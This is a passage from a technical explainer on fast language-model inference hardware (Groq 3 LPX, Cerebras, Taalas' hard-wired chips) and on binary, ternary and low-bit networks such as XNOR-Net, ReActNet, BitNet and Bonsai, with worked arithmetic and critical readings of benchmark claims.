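Sixty-two chips is only a minimum, because the KV caches need space too. For Llama 3 8B, a 4,000-token text has a 537 MB cache, which is slightly too big for one Groq 3 chip. A 100,000-token text needs about 13 GB, or 27 chips, for each user. After loading the model's 16-bit weights, a rack of 256 Groq chips could hold the caches of eight such texts, and a single Rubin GPU could hold twenty. Both could hold more texts for models with smaller caches.

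Batching also helps the Groq chip much less than it helps an H100. The Groq chip can perform 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and read 150 trillion bytes, so it reaches its peak speed at 8 operations per byte. Each token in a batch contributes two operations for every one-byte weight, so four tokens are enough to reach that peak. An H100 can share each weight it fetches among almost 300 users. SRAM therefore offers its largest advantage when an operator serves one user at a time, which is also the most expensive way to run a machine.

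### The August 2026 test

Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed of AI services, ran the first outside test of Groq 3 LPX in August 2026. It used Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with 100,000-token prompts. The Groq system generated a median of 3,431 tokens a second, about four times as many as the next-fastest service, which generated 870. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) identifies that service as Cerebras's and gives its speed as 882 tokens a second.

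The test conditions favoured Groq. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, to a private endpoint (an address through which programs use the model) that Nvidia had not yet opened to the public. The competing services were public and were also handling other customers' requests. In its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis says that its results represent what customers experience, not the hardware's maximum performance. The figure of 870 therefore doesn't measure how fast a Cerebras machine would be with a single user, and the fourfold lead comes from comparing a machine under ideal conditions with services under load. The test also didn't measure what the speed costs or how many people a rack could serve at that speed.

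The measured speed is far below the limit set by memory bandwidth. At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. If 62 chips read their weights simultaneously, the reading would take 3 microseconds, and the arithmetic at peak speed would take less than one. Reading the KV cache doesn't seem to be the bottleneck either, because the system was no faster with prompts of only 10,000 tokens, at 3,382 tokens a second.

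Communication between the chips, which faster memory would not speed up, could explain much of the remaining time. If the model has 60 layers and the chips combine their results twice in each layer, every token requires 120 exchanges, one after another. If each exchange takes a single hop of 350 nanoseconds, the delays add up to 42 microseconds and limit the speed to about 24,000 tokens a second. With four hops per exchange, they add up to 168 microseconds and the limit drops to about 6,000.

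This is a rough estimate, because Nvidia doesn't give the number of chips in the test or say exactly how it divided the model. If the chips had worked one after another, reading the weights would account for 207 of the 291 microseconds. But Nvidia credits the steady speed partly to "high tensor parallelism", so communication is more likely to be the limit.

Nvidia may also have used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Nvidia measured 4,767 tokens a second on the same model with a set of coding questions, and showed 10,996 in a demonstration, a figure it described as self-reported. Speculative decoding would produce such a spread, because the draft model is right more often when the text is predictable. If Nvidia used it in the Artificial Analysis test, each pass through the large model took longer than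 291 microseconds, and the hardware was even further from its memory ceiling.

### Eight platforms compared

Golden and colleagues' comparison of eight accelerators is less favourable to any one vendor, although it used the first Groq chip. They had access to one Cerebras CS-3, a rack of 72 Groq chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, among other machines. When these machines could not run a model, they used the maker's online service.

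For Llama 3.1 8B at a small batch size, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as the H100, Groq took 30%, and SambaNova's SN-40 took 49%. The CS-3 was 4.4 times as fast as the H100, although it has more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth. The Groq and SambaNova results are less certain because they came from online services.

For larger models, the team calculated performance from the specifications. Llama 3.1 70B needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on how much memory each one has. The upper figure is presumably for Groq, since it equals eight of its racks. The team also calculated the trade-off between latency and energy for texts of 128,000 tokens, with and without communication delays. Groq was among the best choices for decode only when these delays were left out.

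That result may not hold for Groq 3, which has twice as much memory per chip and more than seven times the link bandwidth. The August test shows that the new system can be very fast on a model that fits in one rack. Models of a trillion parameters need several racks, and the links between racks have much less bandwidth than those inside them, so the test doesn't show how fast the system would run such models.

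A wafer-sized processor avoids most of this traffic as long as the model fits. Golden and colleagues report that sending a byte 161 mm across the CS-3 took about 34,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s. This figure needs checking, because the paper's formula divides power by time, whereas energy is power multiplied by time. Keeping a signal on the wafer still seems likely to save energy, since the signal doesn't pass through the circuits that drive an external link. But a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits is too large for one CS-3, so it must be split across wafers, which then have to exchange data too.

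The CS-3 also has to be busy to be efficient. When idle, it drew 80% of its rated power, compared with 20% for the GPUs. The team estimates that it has to be working at least 34% of the time to match a cluster of 32 H100s in energy per token. A popular chatbot could probably keep it busy enough, but a company with occasional bursts of work might not.

Groq's software was a further obstacle. Compiling a model could take more than 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. This is a serious nuisance for researchers who keep changing their models, though it matters little to a service that runs the same model for months. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, with repeated compiler problems. In the end, only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

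### Splitting prefill and decode between chips

Nvidia sells Groq 3 LPX as an addition to its GPUs. The GPUs supply the compute for prefill and the memory for the KV cache, and the Groq chips supply the bandwidth for decode. Nvidia plans to connect the LPX rack to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, with three ways to divide the work between them.

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the Groq chips, which then generate the whole answer. The cache crosses the link once per turn, but it has to fit in the Groq chips' small memory.

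Another arrangement splits each layer of the model. The GPUs keep the cache and perform attention, while the Groq chips perform the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Data must cross between the racks repeatedly for every token, but the amounts are small. The feed-forward weights, unlike the cache, don't grow with the text, so the number of Groq chips depends only on the model.

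That number can still be large. StorageReview calculates that the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, contain about 669 billion weights, or 97.7% of the model. At 8 bits they would fill 1,338 Groq 3 chips, more than five racks. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. Most of the Groq chips' memory would therefore hold weights that are not used for a given token.

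Nvidia's third option is speculative decoding. The draft model runs on the Groq chips and the large model runs on the GPUs, and only the draft tokens cross the link between them.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says these arrangements deliver three to five times the performance of Rubin GPUs alone for a model with two trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of cached text. Nvidia's own chart for a model of that size is a projection based on a scaled-up version of a 120-billion-parameter model.

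Nvidia also claims a 35-fold gain in throughput per megawatt, but Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) shows that the baseline is Blackwell, the previous generation of GPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that Nvidia claims a gain of up to 30 times for the Rubin rack over a Blackwell rack on a coding workload. The new GPUs, rather than the Groq chips, seem to account for most of the 35-fold gain, though the two workloads may differ too much for a direct comparison.

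Cerebras is moving in the same direction. In July 2026 it agreed to use AMD's Helios GPUs for prefill and its own wafers for decode. Its next system, the CS-4, puts three wafer-sized processors in each rack. Cerebras says the CS-4 has 43,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth and generates tokens twice as fast as the CS-3, which would match the doubling of bandwidth. It also says the system is up to 30 times faster than GPUs, though that depends heavily on which GPUs and how many users they serve. There is clearly some demand for fast decode, since OpenAI has signed up for Cerebras capacity and Anthropic charges six times its regular price for a faster version of its service.

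### Building the weights into the circuit

The chip still has to read weights from SRAM, but the operator can load a different model into it. A chip designer can give up that flexibility and make the weights part of the wiring. Each multiplier then has its weight built in, so the chip never has to fetch weights, though it still needs some ordinary memory for the KV cache.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced a chip of this kind in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and the company says it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Taalas acknowledged that the low-precision weights reduce the quality of the answers.

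That speed is 81 times the ceiling of 209 tokens a second for an H100 running the same model at 16 bits, and 20 times the ceiling at 4 bits. The gap is much smaller if the GPU serves many people. With 100 users and texts of 4,000 tokens, the H100's 16-bit ceiling is 4,810 tokens a second in total. If 17,000 tokens a second is also the Taalas chip's total output, the chip produces about 3.5 times as much as that. Using shorter weights on the GPU would narrow the gap further.

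A hard-wired chip becomes obsolete when its model does. Suppose an operator would use a GPU for five years but a hard-wired chip for only one. To match the GPU's purchase cost per token, the hard-wired chip has to produce five times as many tokens a year for each dollar of its price. With 3.5 times the GPU's output, it would have to cost less than about 70% as much. Taalas says its hardware is far cheaper to build and uses far less power. If both claims hold up, the chip could still be worth buying for a year's use.

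Taalas also says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. That is fast for chip-making, but the operator still has to buy and install new hardware, whereas a GPU can load a new model in minutes. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas announced its chip. At 8 billion weights per chip, a larger model the size of DeepSeek R1 would need about 84 chips, and the operator would have to replace all of them for the next version.

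Hard-wiring therefore makes most sense for small models whose task hardly changes, such as transcribing speech. It might also suit the draft model in speculative decoding, where a larger model checks every prediction, as long as the draft model still predicts the larger model's output well after the larger model is updated. Each bit of a weight takes up space on the chip, so a chip could hold a larger model if each weight used fewer bits.

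## How does a network compute with one-bit weights?

A one-bit weight can have only two values, and most binary networks use −1 and +1. A layer with these weights only has to add the inputs whose weight is +1 and subtract the others. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, a processor can compute dozens of products at once with simple logic operations.

### Counting agreements instead of multiplying

The product of two numbers that are each −1 or +1 is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. A binary network stores −1 as the bit 0 and +1 as the bit 1. The logic operation XNOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they are equal and 0 if not, so its output is 1 wherever the product is +1. The popcount instruction then counts the ones.

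If there are N positions and the count is p, then p products are +1 and the other N − p are −1. Their sum is

p − (N − p) = 2p − N

Take the inputs (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the weights (+1, +1, −1, +1):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
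| XNOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The count is 2, and 2×2 − 4 = 0, which is also the sum of the four products. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) gives this rule in its pseudocode. Its circuit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a stored threshold and 0 otherwise, so the next layer also receives bits.

A 32-bit register holds 32 one-bit inputs or weights, and one XNOR instruction compares all 32 inputs with their weights. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) calculated that an Nvidia GPU of the time needed six clock cycles for 32 products: one for the XNOR, four for the popcount and one to add the result to the running sum. At one ordinary product per cycle, the same work takes 32 cycles, so the theoretical speedup is about 5.3 times.

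They then timed the multiplication of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices on a GTX 750, a consumer graphics card. The binary program was 23 times as fast as their own simple program for ordinary numbers, but only 3.4 times as fast as cuBLAS, Nvidia's carefully tuned library. The paper's abstract reports that a small network for reading digits ran 7 times as fast, also compared with the simple program.

Specialised circuits could benefit more from one-bit arithmetic than a GPU. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, a 32-bit multiplier takes up about 200 blocks of logic and an XNOR gate takes up one. Courbariaux and colleagues also expected energy use to fall more than 32-fold, because a binary network needs 32 times fewer memory accesses than a 32-bit one, but they didn't measure the saving. Dedicated hardware could also save work by reusing results when the same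 grid of weights appears more than once. A 3-by-3 grid of binary weights has only 512 possible patterns, and in one of the team's networks only 42% of the grids were unique.

### Training with a hidden full-precision copy

Training changes weights in very small steps, but a one-bit weight can only stay the same or flip. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) therefore keeps a full-precision copy of every weight during training. The network computes with the signs of these stored weights, and training applies its small corrections to the stored weights.

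Suppose a stored weight is 0.10 and each training step lowers it by 0.04. The network uses +1 for the first three steps, as the stored weight falls to 0.06, 0.02 and then −0.02, and uses −1 from the fourth step. If the program had kept only the sign, each step would have turned +1 into 0.96 and then rounded it back to +1, so the weight would never have changed.

The sign function also causes a problem when calculating corrections to the weights. Training uses a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. The program computes the gradient by working backwards through the network and multiplying the slopes of the functions along the way. The sign function is flat everywhere except for its jump at zero, so its slope is zero, and multiplying by it makes the gradient zero.

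The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass applies the sign function, and the backward pass treats it as the identity function, which has a slope of 1. If the error rises at a rate of 0.4 as the binary weight increases, the program uses the same rate for the stored weight and lowers it accordingly. This approximate gradient usually points in a useful direction.

In their 2016 paper, Courbariaux and colleagues binarised the inputs of the layers as well as the weights. They applied the same estimator to both, but set the gradient to zero where the input to the sign function was outside the range from −1 to 1. Without this cut-off, the networks performed significantly worse. They also kept the stored weights within that range, since a weight of 5 has the same sign as a weight of 1 but takes much longer to change sign.

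Binary networks save little in training because the program has to store and update the full-precision weights, and the gradients aren't binary either. Courbariaux and colleagues calculated that BinaryConnect removes about two thirds of the multiplications, which might make training three times as fast on hardware built for the purpose, but they didn't build such hardware. In the 2016 experiments, the binary networks took longer to train than ordinary ones.

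Later methods added more work to training. In *ReActNet*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained their network in two rounds, first with only the inputs binary and then with binary weights too. Together the rounds take roughly 250 passes through a training set of 1.2 million images, and training also requires running a full-precision network for the binary one to imitate. Some methods train binary weights without keeping a full-precision copy of them, according to an overview in *G-Net* (2025), but the best-known image networks all keep one.

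Binary weights barely reduce accuracy on small tasks. BinaryConnect's error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, was 9.9%, against 10.6% for the same network with ordinary weights. The team argues that the rounding acts as noise and stops the network from memorising its training examples. A version with random rounding reached 8.3%, but it used the full-precision weights at inference, so it would not have run faster. When the inputs were also binary, the error rate in the 2016 paper was 10.2% in one implementation and 11.4% in another.

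### XNOR-Net's scale factors

ImageNet is a much harder test, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) say they were the first to evaluate binary networks on it. Their main addition was a scale factor for each filter, a set of weights that slides across the input of a convolutional network's layer. Keeping only the signs of the weights discards their size, and the scale factor restores the average size.

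Let W be a filter's list of n weights. The aim is to find a list B of −1s and +1s and a positive number α that make αB as close to W as possible. "Close" here means that the sum of the squared differences is small:

J = ‖W − αB‖² = α²(B·B) − 2α(W·B) + W·W

The last term doesn't depend on B or α. B·B is always n, because each of its n entries is −1 or +1 and has a square of 1. Only W·B depends on the choice of B, and since α is positive, J is smallest when W·B is largest. Each entry of B should therefore have the same sign as the matching weight:

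B = sign(W)

W·B is then the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|Wᵢ|. To find the best α, set the derivative of J with respect to α to zero:

2αn − 2Σ|Wᵢ| = 0, so α = Σ|Wᵢ| ÷ n

The best scale for a filter is the mean absolute value of its weights. The remaining squared error is the number of weights times the variance of their absolute values, so the approximation would be exact if all the weights in the filter had the same absolute value.

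The small layer worked by hand at the start had weights 2, −1 and 0.5 for its first output and 1, 3 and −2 for its second, with inputs 1, 2 and 4. For the first output, B is (+1, −1, +1) and α is 3.5 ÷ 3, or about 1.17. The approximate output is 1.17 × (1 − 2 + 4) = 3.5, while the exact output is 2. For the second, α is 2, so the approximate output is 2 × (1 + 2 − 4) = −2, while the exact output is −1. These errors are large, but a real filter has hundreds or thousands of weights, whose errors partly cancel, and training adjusts the weights to work well after rounding.

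To use XNOR, the network has to binarise the inputs too. XNOR-Net replaces a list of inputs X with βH, where H contains the signs of the inputs and β is their mean absolute value. The sum of products then becomes

X·W ≈ αβ(H·B)

and XNOR and popcount can compute H·B. This step assumes that the sizes of the inputs are unrelated to the sizes of the weights. In a convolution, β differs for every patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap, so computing each β separately would repeat much of the work. XNOR-Net first averages the absolute inputs over all channels (the layers of values that describe each point of an image, such as red, green and blue), then averages the result over each patch.

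In the small layer, the inputs 1, 2 and 4 are all positive, so they all become +1 and the differences between them are lost. With β at 7 ÷ 3, the second output becomes 2 × 2.33 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 4.7, when it should be −1. XNOR-Net therefore normalises the inputs to an average of about zero before taking their signs. It also moves pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, to after the convolution, because pooling straight after the sign function would turn nearly every value into +1.

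On AlexNet, an image network with 61 million weights, using this order of steps raised ImageNet accuracy from 30.3% to 44.2%. When only the weights were binary, accuracy was 56.8% with the formula for α and 46.2% when the network had to learn its scale factors as extra parameters. The input scale β mattered much less, since leaving it out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Where the 58-fold speed-up comes from

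Suppose a filter covers n positions in each of c channels. At each place where the filter stops on the image, an ordinary convolution needs cn multiply-accumulates. The binary version needs cn binary operations, but a 64-bit processor can perform 64 of them at once, so they count as cn ÷ 64 steps. One more ordinary operation applies the scale. The speed-up is therefore

cn ÷ (cn/64 + 1) = 64cn ÷ (cn + 64)

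It can never exceed 64, and it is small when the filter covers few values:

| Channels (c) | Filter positions (n) | Theoretical speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9 (3 by 3) | 62.3 |
| 256 | 1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 9 (3 by 3) | 19.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 |

Rastegari and colleagues use this formula to justify keeping the first and last layers in full precision, because the first layer has only three channels (red, green and blue) and the last uses 1×1 filters. The formula only weakly supports this choice for the last layer, which has many channels and could still run about 50 times faster. They probably also wanted to preserve accuracy.

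The team measured the paper's headline speed-up of 58 times on a CPU, using one convolution with 256 channels, 3-by-3 filters and a 14-by-14 input. The formula gives a theoretical speed-up of 62 times for that convolution. The team doesn't name the processor. The timing also leaves out allocating and accessing memory, which is a serious omission because memory access often takes longer than the arithmetic. The published abstract qualifies the figure as "in terms of number of the high precision operations", although the paper itself gives 58 as the measured speed-up.

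The formula also assumes that the CPU performs only one ordinary multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. Many CPUs have vector instructions that process eight or more 32-bit numbers at once. Against a well-written ordinary convolution that used them, the speedup would be much smaller, though vector instructions can speed up some binary operations too. In the GPU test from the same year, the speedup fell from 23 times to 3.4 times when the baseline was a tuned library.

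The gain for the whole network is also smaller than the 58-fold gain in one convolution. An ordinary ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, needs 1.82 billion operations per image according to *SURGE* (2026). Liu and colleagues put the XNOR-Net version at 167 million, or 11 times fewer.

Binary weights take up one thirty-second of the space of 32-bit weights, but alone they save little arithmetic. Replacing each multiplication and addition with a single addition or subtraction should double the speed, but Rastegari and colleagues acknowledge that this brings no gain on CPUs that can already multiply and add in one step.

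### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives XNOR-Net's top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's first guess is correct.

| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3% | 65.5% | not reported |

Rastegari and colleagues' abstract differs between the preprint and the published conference version on the first row. In the preprint's abstract, AlexNet with binary weights is 2.9% less accurate than the full-precision network, while in the published one the accuracy is "the same". The published wording fits the results, 56.8% and 56.6%, which also appear in the body of the preprint, so the preprint's abstract may be out of date.

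Binary weights matched full-precision accuracy only on AlexNet with ordinary inputs. They lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 5.8 on the GoogLeNet variant. AlexNet is large for its accuracy, so it may have had more capacity to spare. Making the inputs binary too lowered accuracy by another 12.6 points on AlexNet and 9.6 on ResNet-18.

XNOR-Net's lead over earlier binary methods is also uncertain. In the paper's tests, AlexNet reached 27.9% accuracy with the 2016 method of Courbariaux and colleagues, 16.3 points below XNOR-Net. But *1 bit is all we need* (2025) reports 41.8% for a binarised AlexNet from the same period, which would reduce the lead to 2.4 points. Scale factors clearly helped in XNOR-Net's experiments, but a better training procedure seems to have recovered much of the same accuracy without them.

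### How later image networks narrowed the gap

A binary layer computes more information than it passes on. With 32 channels and a 3-by-3 filter, it adds up 288 products, and the sum can take 289 values. The sign function then reduces these to two. *Bi-Real Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) added a shortcut that carries the value past the sign function and adds it to the output of the next convolution. This takes one extra addition per value and no extra memory.

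Together with changes to the training method, the shortcuts raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network to 56.4%. A 34-layer version reached 62.2% and a 152-layer version 64.5%. The abstract describes the 18-layer result as 10% better than earlier methods such as XNOR-Net, which is a relative gain equal to 5.2 percentage points. For the 18- and 34-layer networks as a whole, the team reports savings of up to 16 times in memory and 19 times in computation.

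ReActNet addressed another weakness of the sign function, its fixed switching point at zero. If most of a channel's values lie slightly above zero, nearly all of them become +1, and a small downward shift would make nearly all of them −1. ReActNet learns a separate switching point for each channel. It also learns how to shift and bend each convolution's output values. It is trained to match the probabilities that a full-precision network assigns to all the categories, instead of learning only from the correct label.

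Liu and colleagues tested these changes separately. Their starting network reached 61.1%. Imitating the full-precision network raised this to 62.5%, and the learned switching points and shifts raised it to 69.4%. The same network in full precision reached 72.4%, and a variant that kept some extra convolutions in full precision reached 71.4%.

ReActNet has a different structure from the earlier networks, so part of its improvement comes from the new design. These results on ResNet-18 or close variants of it, all with binary weights and inputs, make a fairer comparison:

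| Method | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binarized Neural Networks (2016) | 42.2% |
| XNOR-Net (2016) | 51.2% |
| Bi-Real Net (2018) | 56.4% |
| Real-to-Binary Net (2020) | 65.4% |
| Bi-Real Net with ReActNet's changes (2020) | 65.5% |
| Full precision | 69.3% |

In four years, the gap on this network shrank from 27 points to about 4. Most of the gain came from better training and from letting more full-precision information through the network. The weights in the binary layers stayed at one bit.

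ReActNet's low operation count depends on the favourable assumption that hardware runs binary operations 64 times as fast as ordinary ones. The network performs 4.82 billion binary operations per image, almost three times as many as XNOR-Net's ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues divide this number by 64 and add the ordinary operations to get a total of 87 million. If binary operations were only 5.3 times as fast, as in the 2016 GPU estimate, the total would be about 920 million. That is half as many operations as an ordinary ResNet-18 needs, but six times as many as a half-width MobileNetV1, a compact full-precision network that reaches 63.7% accuracy.

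Progress has been slow since then. In 2026, *SURGE* improved the way gradients pass through the sign function. On ResNet-18, it beat RBONN, the best earlier method in its tests, by 0.6 points when it binarised weights and inputs together and by 0.2 points with two rounds of training. *1 bit is all we need* still says that one-bit models generally lose accuracy on complex tasks.

### Where binary image networks run

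Binary networks are most useful in small devices, which have little memory and run on batteries. They suit custom chips and FPGAs, where many XNOR gates fit in the space of one multiplier. ReActNet takes up only 4.6 MB, but *FracBNN* (2020), which adapts binary networks to FPGAs, points out that ReActNet's first layer still needs floating-point arithmetic. A small chip would need extra circuits just for that layer.

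*PiC-BNN* (2026) describes an accelerator that computes inside its memory. It uses content-addressable memory, which compares an incoming row of bits with all its stored rows at once. This suits a binary network, which computes by counting matching bits. The memory holds 128 kilobits, or about 131,000 one-bit weights. The smallest network in Google's 2017 TPU tests had almost 40 times as many weights, so a chip of this size can run only very simple models without reloading weights.

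Researchers have also applied binary networks to more demanding tasks. The 50-layer Bi-Real Net came within 0.3% of a full-precision network at estimating distances in images. *Learning 1-Bit LiDAR-based Localization with Auxiliary Objective* (2026) uses a binary version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to work out a position from laser scans. It still relies on the sign function, the mean absolute weight and a substitute gradient. *Zeros can be Informative* (2026) uses a binary network to outline the parts of an image. The network runs on the matrix units of Nvidia GPUs, so some of the benefit may be available without a custom chip.

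All of these systems binarise the inputs as well as the weights, because small devices need to save arithmetic. A large language model generating text for one user is limited mainly by memory traffic, so it could run much faster with one-bit weights alone and avoid the further loss of accuracy from binary inputs.

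## How few bits can a large language model use?

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers. They can then quantise the finished model, which means rounding its weights to a format with fewer bits. This takes little computation, and anyone who has the weights can do it, but the model was not trained to compensate for the rounding.

Developers can also build the rounding into training, for two different purposes. Ternary models such as BitNet are trained with rounding so that they take fewer resources to run, but they train no faster than ordinary models. Four-bit pretraining speeds up the training run itself by doing most of its multiplications in 4-bit arithmetic.

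### Three values per weight

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, introduced BitNet b1.58, a language model from Microsoft Research whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. The rounding rule uses γ, the mean absolute value of all the weights in a matrix:

ternary weight = W ÷ γ, rounded to the nearest whole number and limited to the range from −1 to 1

Weights whose absolute value is less than half the average absolute value become 0, and the others become 1 or −1, depending on their sign. Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −1.0. Their mean absolute value is 0.6, and dividing by it gives 1.5, −0.17, 0.67 and −1.67, which become 1, 0, 1 and −1. With inputs 6, 2, 1 and 3, the ternary layer computes 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 and multiplies the result by 0.6 to get 2.4, compared with 2.6 from the original weights.

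The layer adds the first and third inputs, skips the second and subtracts the fourth, so the only multiplication left is by γ. XNOR-Net used the same kind of average as a scale factor, but its weights could not be zero, so it could not skip an input. As in binary networks, training uses a hidden copy of the weights at higher precision.

A list of n ternary weights has 3ⁿ possible states, so storing it takes at least log₂(3ⁿ) bits, or about 1.58 bits per weight. Five weights have 243 possible states and would fit in a byte, which has 256. The team's later GPU program packs only four weights into each byte, presumably because four are easier to unpack, so each weight takes 2 bits.

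Each layer's inputs are 8-bit integers, so the additions are integer additions. The team estimates that this cuts the energy for the arithmetic in matrix multiplications 71-fold. That estimate excludes the energy for moving data and assumes a chip that replaces the multiplications with additions.

To test accuracy, the team trained ternary and 16-bit models of the same sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

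| Parameters | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity, ternary | Speed-up on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 1.23 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 1.67 |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 2.71 |

The gap closes as the models grow, and at 3 billion parameters the ternary model is slightly better. A 16-bit network can represent everything a ternary one can, so it should do at least as well if trained equally well. The reversal may be noise, or the training settings may have suited the ternary model better.

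The paper's largest speed claim is for a model with 70 billion parameters, whose accuracy it does not report. On two GPUs with 160 GB of memory in total, the ternary version produced 8.9 times as many tokens a second as the 16-bit version. Most of this gain came from larger batches. At 16 bits, the weights take up 140 GB and leave only 20 GB for the users' KV caches. At 2 bits, they take up 17.5 GB and leave about 142 GB. But 4-bit weights would leave 125 GB, so a 4-bit model could probably have achieved most of the gain.

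### The two-billion-parameter model of 2025

A year later the team released a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with five open 16-bit models of similar size. The memory figures leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The score is an average over 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and conversation.

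| Model | Training tokens | Memory | Time per token on a CPU | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4 trillion | 0.4 GB | 29 ms | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 2.6 GB | 65 ms | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 2.0 GB | 48 ms | 44.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.4 GB | 41 ms | 43.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 3.2 GB | 67 ms | 48.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 GB | 124 ms | 42.1 |

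BitNet's average score came within about one point of Qwen2.5's, with less than a sixth of the memory. It was only 2.2 times as fast, so speed again improved much less than memory use. BitNet was better at school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, while Qwen2.5 led by 7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 12 on a coding test.

The results show that a ternary model can compete with good small models of early 2025. They don't show how much the rounding reduced accuracy, because the models differ in their training data as well as their number format, and the team didn't train a 16-bit version of its model.

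The 16-bit baselines also make the memory saving look larger than it would be in practice, since people often run small models in 4 bits. The team tested Qwen2.5 with its trained weights rounded to 4-bit integers, which reduced its memory to 0.7 GB. In that comparison, its average score fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with GPTQ, a standard rounding method, and to 51.2 with another method, AWQ. BitNet scored 55.0 and was still smaller, but the 4-bit Qwen2.5 kept its lead on MMLU, with about 58% against 53%.

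Rounding an already trained model to ternary weights worked badly at the time. A version of Llama 3 8B converted to 1.58 bits averaged 49.8 on 11 benchmarks, and a converted Falcon 3 7B averaged 50.8. The 2-billion-parameter BitNet, which was trained with ternary weights from the start, averaged 60.7. Ma and colleagues planned to train models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to find out whether ternary models perform as well as 16-bit ones at larger sizes.

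### Larger ternary models in 2026

*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites several newer ternary models. DeepGrove's Maple has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. OpenBMB released the BitCPM-CANN family, and the start-up PrismML released the Bonsai models. The largest of these appears to be Ternary Bonsai 27B. According to its model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, PrismML derived it from the existing model Qwen3.6-27B without changing the architecture.

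The model's 27.3 billion weights would take up about 55 GB at 16 bits each. The card for a companion model, *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, lists the ternary version at 7.2 GB, or 2.1 bits per weight, and claims that it keeps 95% of the 16-bit model's performance. A one-bit version takes up about 3.9 GB and fits on a recent iPhone.

In Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, the ternary model averages 93.4 in mathematics and 86.0 in coding, against 95.3 and 88.7 for the 16-bit original. That means about 40% more errors in mathematics and 25% more in coding. Its scores fall further in following instructions, working with images and agentic tasks, where the model takes many steps on its own.

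The same article compares Bonsai with IQ2_XXS, a common format for rounding finished models to about 2 bits. The 2-bit version's score dropped to 57.5 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while the ternary Bonsai stayed at about 88 to 91. Yet the 2-bit version still scored 89 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test. Such a test can therefore miss serious damage that shows up when a model has to reason through many steps without a mistake.

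PrismML also promotes a measure called intelligence density, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a model's error rate, divided by the model's size in gigabytes. The one-bit Bonsai scores 0.53. A 0.4 GB model that got half its answers wrong would score 2.5, so the measure strongly favours small models even when they are much less accurate.

The accuracy figures for Bonsai appear to come from PrismML itself. Outside work on ternary models has dealt more with speed. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), for example, measures the memory use and speed of Microsoft's BitNet on Apple, Intel and AMD processors, and describes BitNet as the only sizeable public ternary model at the time. It uses ordinary PyTorch as the baseline, which treats the ternary weights as floating-point numbers, so part of any speed-up comes from the weak baseline. If outside tests confirm PrismML's claim of 95%, methods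 for converting finished models have improved a great deal since 2025.

### Four bits and a shared scale

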